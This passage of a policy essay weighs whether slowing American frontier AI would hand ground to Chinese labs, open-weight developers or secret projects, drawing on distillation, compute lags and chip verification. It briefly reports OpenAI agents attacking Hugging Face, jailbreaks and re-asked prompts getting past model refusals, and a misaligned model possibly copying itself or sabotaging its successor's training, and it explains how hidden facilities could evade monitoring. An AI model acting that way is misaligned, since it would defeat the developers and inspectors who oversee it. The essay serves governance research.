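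A halt in training would also leave the leader's existing models in use, and some customers could be distilling them. A follower could keep copying until it had nearly caught up, and copying would stop helping only when it tried to go further. So fast-following may do little to lengthen the time a leader can safely stop, and more to slow the rival afterwards. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil outside models, partly because he thought imitation can close a gap but makes it hard to overtake.

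Delaying releases would also hold back Chinese developers, who learn from American models. ChinaTalk supposes that this fast-following is worth six months of progress to China and that American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance would hardly change. Delaying releases does not slow the development of capabilities, so it would not reduce the danger from models that companies use internally. Combining delays with limits on compute might slow development while protecting the lead. ChinaTalk expects that restricting American companies' compute or automated research would use up much of the lead, but not all of it.

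Duration matters more than any of these refinements. Even 14 months is short compared with the several years Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. The American advantage in chips may not last. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project concedes in an earlier defence of its forecasts that China would be in a strong position if very rapid AI progress came only then. An American slowdown that postponed the most dangerous years from 2028 to 2033 would therefore give up some of the chip advantage it depended on.

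### What happened when American companies cut off access

Events in the autumn of 2026 provided some evidence about how Chinese developers manage with less American help. Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Then, from 19 November, an American rule required a licence before data centres abroad could rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

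*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, said that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected to take 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it lost all its overseas compute.

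A doubled interval resembles the halved pace in the worked example, but Moonshot's estimate is about losing chips and does not show what would happen if American companies stopped advancing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution separates the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models soon, and limits on compute to have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. Release dates are also only a rough guide to capability. In the week Reuters published its report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches much larger models.

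When data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta. So if one American company slowed down, Chinese developers could go on learning from the others. They would lose this source of progress only if all the leading American companies slowed down.

The safeguards against copying may fail. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, its edits and test runs remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, so others can copy them. Programming is the most important ability for automating AI research, and in ChinaTalk's view it is also where China has gained most from American models.

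The United States still has considerable influence over how fast China, its main rival, advances. Rodriguez reports that American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the United States slowed its own companies, it could also restrict China's supply of chips, which would lower *f* as well as *l*. How much this would help is uncertain. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

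### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Anthropic offers three pieces of evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse dangerous requests about CBRN weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Several of these developers also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

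This is good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but it is less informative about loss of control, because a company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests and still be careless about what its own agents do, as OpenAI showed with the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra. There is no comparable evidence on how well Chinese companies supervise their agents. Few of them publish evaluations, so a lack of reported incidents would not be reassuring.

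Chinese companies may be less careful partly because they are behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. A developer short of chips also has less computing power for testing, and one with weaker models has had less reason to test them. If so, Chinese companies should become more careful as their models become more dangerous, but in the race model a follower close behind is the most tempted to cut corners. Neither prediction has been tested near the frontier.

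The Chinese government could also intervene. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses what it will do when a Chinese company matches Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities led the White House to create what is in effect an approval process for frontier models. The options in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* range from letting companies release such models freely, through limiting access to selected partners, to full nationalisation. A state that fears cyberattacks and values control has its own reasons to hold back dangerous models, so China might not continue at full speed. However, a government might restrict releases while speeding up development.

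How much it matters who leads depends on which catastrophe one fears. If an AI that nobody can control is likely to kill everyone, which country builds it hardly matters, except that some countries may be more careful than others. If AI remains controllable, the leader's intentions matter a great deal. Anthropic's main concern about China is that powerful AI would let the Communist Party repress people without depending on human enforcers. That danger would remain even if China solved every technical safety problem, and someone who thinks it much more likely than loss of control could conclude that a year's delay would do more harm than good.

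### Racing with weak security

A lead is useful only while rivals cannot steal the technology behind it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out foreign intelligence services, so if these companies raced to superhuman AI, China could get the same capabilities right afterwards. Slowing capabilities while quickly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered.

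Suppose American companies would build a dangerous model in month 12 and Chinese companies, without theft, would match it in month 19. If China steals the model at once, the seven-month lead disappears. Now suppose the American companies take six more months, finish in month 18 and prevent the theft. If Chinese progress is unaffected, the lead is one month. If Chinese developers are also delayed by six months because they have weaker models to copy, the lead is still seven months. Slowing down leaves a larger lead in both cases, but only because the example assumes that theft is certain without the delay and impossible with it.

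Neither extreme is realistic. A company could also improve security without slowing down, so defenders of a slowdown need to explain why racing hinders security, perhaps because skilled staff are scarce or companies are reluctant to accept rules that make research less convenient. Even six months may be too short to secure a model against a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with a sixteenth of the compute it could run far fewer copies. The reply is therefore a good objection to assuming that a lead in research is a lead in practice, but it supports a slowdown only if companies use the time to secure their models.

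### Slowing alone or together

The US administration opposes a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a September 2026 news feature named after the employees' statement, reports President Trump's view that slowing down would let China catch up quickly, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Rodriguez points out that Sacks had also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

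Alexander finds this combination of positions hard to defend. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion in 2025, which mainly required disclosure and testing, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training and reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. At 11-fold annual growth, that would shorten the American lead by three days. Selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by roughly eight months. His figures are convincing about those laws, but they do not cover a real slowdown. If American companies gave up three quarters of their compute, a 16-fold advantage would fall to fourfold. That is half the advantage on a logarithmic scale, or about 6.5 of IFP's 13 months. Alexander accepts that the Chinese threat would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

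Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. He therefore wants export controls and measures against distillation to make that lead as large as possible. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Both approaches depend on the government measuring the gap accurately and acting in time, but the measurements above differ by several months.

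They also require a government willing to use the lead to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, such as China's engineers or its electricity supply, although neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If she is right, widening the lead would not by itself make a slowdown more likely.

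The Chinese government has dismissed American calls for a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times who see the proposals as an attempt to contain China, and one who predicts that no company will slow down. Chip controls and measures against distillation give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they also strengthen Chinese suspicion that slowing is a pretext for containing China, making an agreement harder to reach.

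Most supporters of a pause want one that binds both the United States and China. PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for an international treaty that includes China, and expects China to want it if the treaty guarantees that other nations will stop too. If rivals also stopped, most of the argument about a lost lead would no longer apply. Compliance would have to be verifiable, because a country that secretly continued could gain a lead as long as the pause itself. The AI Futures Project hopes that an American slowdown might come first and lead to an agreement, either because China also wants AI to develop safely or because conditions change. Alexander likewise suggests that visible American caution could strengthen the people in China who argue for safety. Nothing in Beijing's public response so far shows that this would happen, but Beijing was responding to a proposal that came with tighter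 controls on China.

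## Would open-weight developers take over the restricted work?

A rival company or country adds danger mainly by overtaking a more careful leader. An open-weight developer can add danger even while behind, because once it publishes a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack, anyone can use that model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters). The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban those who misuse it, improve its safeguards and withdraw it. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines. A developer can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse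 that training easily. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals by DeepSeek's V4-Pro just by asking again. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits without any pushback.

This makes a mistake harder to correct. A country that sees its lead shrinking can end its slowdown and let its companies speed up, but that would not recall model weights already published.

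Work could move to open models if users switched to them, if researchers and investors left for open projects, or if developers kept improving models with training runs too small for the rules to cover. David Sacks made this kind of argument in a July 2026 post, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

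### Have users switched?

The use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, even though no long slowdown was in force. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. But downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software can download the same model repeatedly, while a company that serves a model to thousands of people may download it only once. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which cannot replace a frontier model on hard tasks.

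Better evidence of use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight. But TBPN Digest (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's language-model traffic at only 1% to 2%, and developers who use closed models usually buy directly from the company that makes them. Mozilla estimated in July that open models had about a third of the whole market's usage and 4% of its revenue. Half of the developers it surveyed used both open and closed models, so many could switch quickly if a closed model became unavailable.

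Price explains much of the growth in the use of open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models, because most corporate work does not need the smartest model available. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites privacy, security and control over the model. Growth for these reasons would probably continue even if frontier AI were not slowed, so critics cannot count it as a harm caused by slowing.

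The closest thing to a test came in June 2026. Anthropic released a powerful model, Fable 5, on 9 June, and three days later the American government ordered the company to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, 2026). *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7%.

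GLM traffic seems to have risen more because of a new model than because of the suspension. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at a tenth of Fable 5's price. GLM traffic stayed below its usual level for the three days after the suspension, then rose fivefold on the day of the announcement. Anthropic's customers also did not leave in large numbers. Its traffic was about 5.6 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the last week of June, compared with about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Some users may have switched because of the suspension, but these data can't show whether they did.

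In a clearer case, Hugging Face staff investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents first sent the attack logs to closed frontier models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A restriction clearly caused this switch, but it was a safety filter, and the work was defensive. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

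A slowdown in development would also give users less reason to switch to open models than a suspension does, since they could keep using the closed models they already had. The pressure to switch would grow only as open models caught up.

### Would researchers and investors follow?

Users who switch to open models make them more capable only if they bring money or useful data, and a 4% share of revenue suggests that they have brought little money so far. Investors have provided more. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* reports that the French company Mistral, which sells open-weight models as a way for customers to stay independent, raised €3 billion in the largest funding round of any European technology company. The round closed at about the time of Amodei's September essay, so the investors had probably decided before it appeared. Xataka does not link their decision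 to restrictions on frontier companies.

American frontier companies have paused some of their work, but only for weeks at a time, which is too short to show whether researchers would leave during a slowdown lasting years. Those who left would bring knowledge of unpublished methods, which could help an open project a great deal, but they could not bring their old employer's chips.

Some open developers expect to lose from a slowdown. David Bellamy works for the Institute of Foundation Models, an open developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best American ones. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he predicts that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He assumes that the freeze would bind his institute too, but skilled people and investors have a reason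 to move to open projects only if the rules exempt those projects.

### Is there room below a compute threshold?

Several strong open models have used much less training compute than older closed ones. Epoch AI gives these estimates, with scores on its capabilities index:

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
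| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A rule that covered only training runs larger than GPT-4's would have permitted both open models, although they score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4. The limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would have prohibited both.

These figures show that developers can do advanced work below a high threshold, but they are not evidence that a rule would push work below it. DeepSeek and Moonshot kept their training runs small because they had few chips, not because a law required it. A company bound by a threshold could also work below it and keep its weights closed.

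### How far do open models trail?

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the simulations Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

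Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter version. It scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to beat that score, reaching 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The average difference in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. It was eight points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

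AISI measured how far two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged behind closed models on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks. AISI's summary of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

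AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and these have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results cover only hacking, and they do not show whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The tests differ, so this does not establish that the gap has grown.

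### A frontier model withheld for six months

Suppose a company has a dangerous model ready to release today but withholds it for six months. Suppose also that open-weight developers usually match a new frontier model four months after its release.

If the open developer learns nothing from the frontier release, its model arrives in month 4 whether or not the company waits. If the company does wait, the strongest model available to the public for the next two months is one that nobody can monitor or recall. The delay does not bring the open model forward, so the critic can blame it only for the extra people who adopt that model during those two months and for the loss of any defences that others would have built with earlier access to the closed one. The delay also prevents anyone from misusing the closed model while the company withholds it.

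If the open developer depends entirely on the frontier release, it cannot start catching up until month 6, and its model arrives in month 10. The delay then postpones the open model by the full six months.

Most cases lie in between. If *d* is the share of the delay that passes on to the open developer, its model arrives in month 4 + 6*d*, which is before the frontier model only if *d* is less than one third. The table also shows how long defenders, such as security teams, can work with the frontier model before the open one appears.

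| Share of the delay passed on | Open model arrives | Preparation time if defenders get access now | Preparation time if defenders wait for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 4 | 4 months | none |
| One third | month 6 | 6 months | none |
| Half | month 7 | 7 months | 1 month |
| All | month 10 | 10 months | 4 months |

Without any delay, defenders would have four months. If the company gives defenders early access while withholding the model from everyone else, they never have less time than that and usually have more. If it withholds the model from defenders too, they lose time unless the open developer is completely dependent.

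Nobody has measured *d*, the share of a delay that passes on to open-weight developers. ChinaTalk's example of a six-month delay assumes that roughly all of it passes on to Chinese developers, so *d* is about 1. The share would be smaller if only one company held back while its competitors released equally good models. The result also depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. If the lag is seven months, even a fully independent open model would arrive a month after a frontier release delayed by six months.

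If all closed companies instead stopped development for six months, an unrestricted open developer that kept its full pace would be two months ahead when they resumed. At half its usual pace, it would still be a month behind. Open developers could therefore take the lead during a pause, but only if they were independent enough to keep moving quickly.

### Chips, defences and rules

Defenders of slowing doubt that open-weight developers are so independent of the frontier. The leading ones are mostly Chinese companies that are short of chips and learn from American models, so slowing the frontier should slow them too. ChinaTalk cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many.

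AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but how much it helps depends on how quickly they can act. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to them. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. Months of warning do little against this kind of attack unless software companies use the time to deliver updates faster.

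Governments could also base rules on capability. A rule for any model that showed dangerous abilities in certain tests would cover small developers, open developers and efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. Xataka objects that closed companies could easily satisfy the capability checks Amodei proposes, while open developers could not, because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights. That description is fair. The rule would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, which supporters of a slowdown may well want. Developers could still publish the weights of less capable models.

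The harder problem is that restrictions may not reach many open models. Copies of Chinese models are already on machines worldwide, and Xataka warns that American and European rules would mainly slow the open developers there. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly does not yet cover open models. Mozilla's September report says Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it. A slowdown built on the current American framework would therefore leave out the developers most likely to publish what others withheld.

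### Could open models reduce the risk?

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues against a ban. Nvidia argues that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that openness lets many separate teams find and fix flaws. It adds that relying only on closed models is not automatically safe, because attackers can breach them. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips on which people run open models, but AISI also credits open models with real benefits. Users can run them without sending private data to a provider, and some safety research requires access to the weights. For instance, the automated alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues used small open-weight models.

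The Next Web reports a dispute about how much defenders gain. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

These benefits are a good reason to keep the open models that already exist, but a weaker reason to publish a model much more dangerous than any of them. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would read malicious code. A closed company could have given verified defenders a version with fewer filters, though the attack data would have left Hugging Face's own machines. Wider scrutiny also helps less after publication than before it. A developer can decide not to publish the weights if outside researchers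 find a dangerous ability beforehand, but cannot take back copies that attackers have already downloaded.

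## Would frontier work move into secrecy?

Belrose predicted that a pause would push AI research underground. Secret work could take three forms. A private group may train a model illegally. A government may run a classified programme, whether or not a treaty bans it. And a company may lawfully develop a model but keep it internal because of the rules or its own caution.

### What secrecy adds to the danger

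An illegal laboratory would expose itself if it invited outside experts to test its model, openly recruited safety researchers or reported an accident. Belrose expected such laboratories to put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones. That is plausible, since people willing to break a safety law are unlikely to be especially cautious.

If frontier work moved into secrecy, the public would learn less about incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, documented what had happened. If the agents had belonged to an illegal project, Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in, but nobody could have explained why the agents did it, and other developers would have had less chance to correct the same fault.

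A classified state programme could afford good safety staff and strong security, but only people with clearance could criticise its decisions. It would also alarm other governments. Lohn (2026) testified to an American congressional commission in April that China could not test Anthropic's Mythos because the model was not available, so China would have to steal it to learn its capabilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos without any ban in force, so even lawful secrecy can give a rival a reason to steal a model.

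A government that cannot see a rival's progress may also overestimate it and take fewer precautions. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, which gives some reason to doubt that secrecy would reduce precautions. But those teams estimate their rivals' strength without bias, so the model does not cover governments that systematically overestimate their rivals.

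### Could an illegal laboratory hide?

Belrose imagined researchers in a country with a pause secretly using hardware in a country without one, perhaps from home. Remote training is possible, since Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. But the owner of the data centre would know that a customer was using thousands of chips for weeks, and the host government could require the owner to identify the customer. The researchers could stay hidden only if that government tolerated them or did not look. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement, which would block part of this route.

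A laboratory with its own hardware needs a building, a power supply and a cooling system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible these are at different sizes. The last two columns of the table show how long each facility would take to complete each of two training runs if its chips worked at half their full speed. The first run uses 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, and the second uses 6.6 × 10²⁵, Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

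| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | 10²⁴ operations | GPT-5's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, odd on so small a building | 2 days | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 months | 42 years |

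A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually detect a facility with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding it, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that the figure is based on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

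Belrose's first prediction therefore looks weak for a private group trying to match the frontier today. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million, and the group would have to buy them without attracting attention. It would also have to recruit people able to do this research, and Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide.

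Her second prediction, that enforcement would weaken as hardware became cheaper and smaller, is much stronger. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in two years. It would then fit in a facility that satellites usually miss, whereas today it needs one that they usually detect. Newer chips would make this happen sooner because they need less power for the same work.

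Developers may also be able to spread training across several sites. Clark (2025) described work at Google DeepMind that cut the network bandwidth needed to train across distant data centres by a factor of about 100. He warned that such methods undermine policies that rely on monitoring large data centres.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the work it banned. Much of it took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak, but they had no detailed account of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of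 one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Several features of this case could recur with AI. A government signed a ban and broke it on a large scale, using civilian research as cover. After an accident, secrecy kept doctors and the public from learning the cause. Suspicion also helped justify the violation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed the United States had given up its own biological weapons. The program employed many people but was not exposed early, so a treaty that relies on whistleblowers may work poorly in a country that punishes them severely.

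The convention, however, provided for no routine inspections, whereas the proposed AI agreements rely on them. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory and use similar equipment. Frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and large data centres are easier to recognise from above than such laboratories. But algorithms are harder to control than germs, because a researcher can store a new method on a laptop or remember it.

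The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can run a large secret programme under a ban, but not that the ban made matters worse. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons for decades before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and without the treaty it might have continued openly on the same scale or a larger one. The treaty can be blamed only for the harm that came from hiding the work, such as the false account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

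### How inspectors would find hidden chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check because frontier AI requires it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: inspectors have to ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, find existing chips, and make sure that nobody uses the monitored ones for forbidden work.

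New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

Existing chips are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch has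 matched only about 15% of all the chips to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do better.

Power records would help only a little. Ten megawatts of constant demand is noticeable, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and warns that a state might be able to generate that much covertly. It rates the use of human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, cameras that show whether anyone has moved or altered the chips, and inspections of suspicious sites. According to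 that paper, all of these would have difficulty detecting a well-hidden facility with disciplined staff, or training spread over many small sites.

MIRI's draft agreement would combine most of these methods to enforce its thresholds for training runs and its ban on groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Intelligence and police agencies in the member countries would search for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could do some of the checking. They would also make sure that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

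The limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than the smallest facility that satellites can reliably find. To find facilities between those sizes, the agreement would depend on tracking chips and on people willing to talk. Scher and colleagues expect distrust to be a problem from the start, because China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible, not how either country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

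### How large could a hidden project be?

The most specific estimates come from the work behind Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes one. If China skilfully diverted chips for a year before the agreement began, and the United States enforced its side competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. It is so large because the scenario has far more chips than exist today.

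The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. If each were equivalent to an H100, 20,000 could perform GPT-5's estimated training run in about eleven weeks, and 280,000 could do it in about five days. A hidden project of this size would therefore be dangerous. A state could hardly hide 280,000 chips in one place, but it might divide them among many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

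Astral Codex Ten reports a more reassuring estimate from the AI Futures Project, that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is compatible with the training times above, because copying a 2025 model takes much less compute than building AI systems that can outpace the rest of the world. However, the estimate depends on the hidden project not obtaining much better methods. Because a secret project could copy better algorithms but not additional compute, Plan A strictly limits progress in algorithms and gains capability mainly from more compute. A reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden methods itself, and that seems to be the weakest point in the estimate.

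A decade would also give inspectors many chances to find the project. If they had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have about an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. If the yearly chance were only 5%, it would have about a 60% chance of staying hidden that long. Nobody has measured the true rate, and the Soviet programme avoided full exposure for more than 15 years.

Deterrence does not require inspectors to find every project. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheater wants above all not to be caught. Such a country will comply if

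*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* is what it would lose if caught, and *G* is what it would gain by cheating. If it expected to lose ten times as much as it could gain, even an 11% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But a government that expected superhuman AI to give it permanent dominance would place an enormous value on *G*, and might also believe that nobody could punish it after it had succeeded.

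### Racing produces secrecy too

Defenders of slowing reply that much of this secrecy would exist even without a slowdown. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if automated research could produce extremely powerful AI within months, companies might well prefer to do that research in secret. The essay also lists obstacles to secrecy: companies may need to serve up-to-date models to many customers to train better ones, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know.

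Governments may also start secret programmes in order to race. An American congressional commission recommended a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that just combining the country's computing power under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI's military and political importance. On this view, delaying an agreement would also make hidden projects more likely.

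Existing secrecy is mostly inside companies. American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise during this time. A misaligned model might, for instance, run copies of itself without permission or sabotage its successor's training. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research says such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

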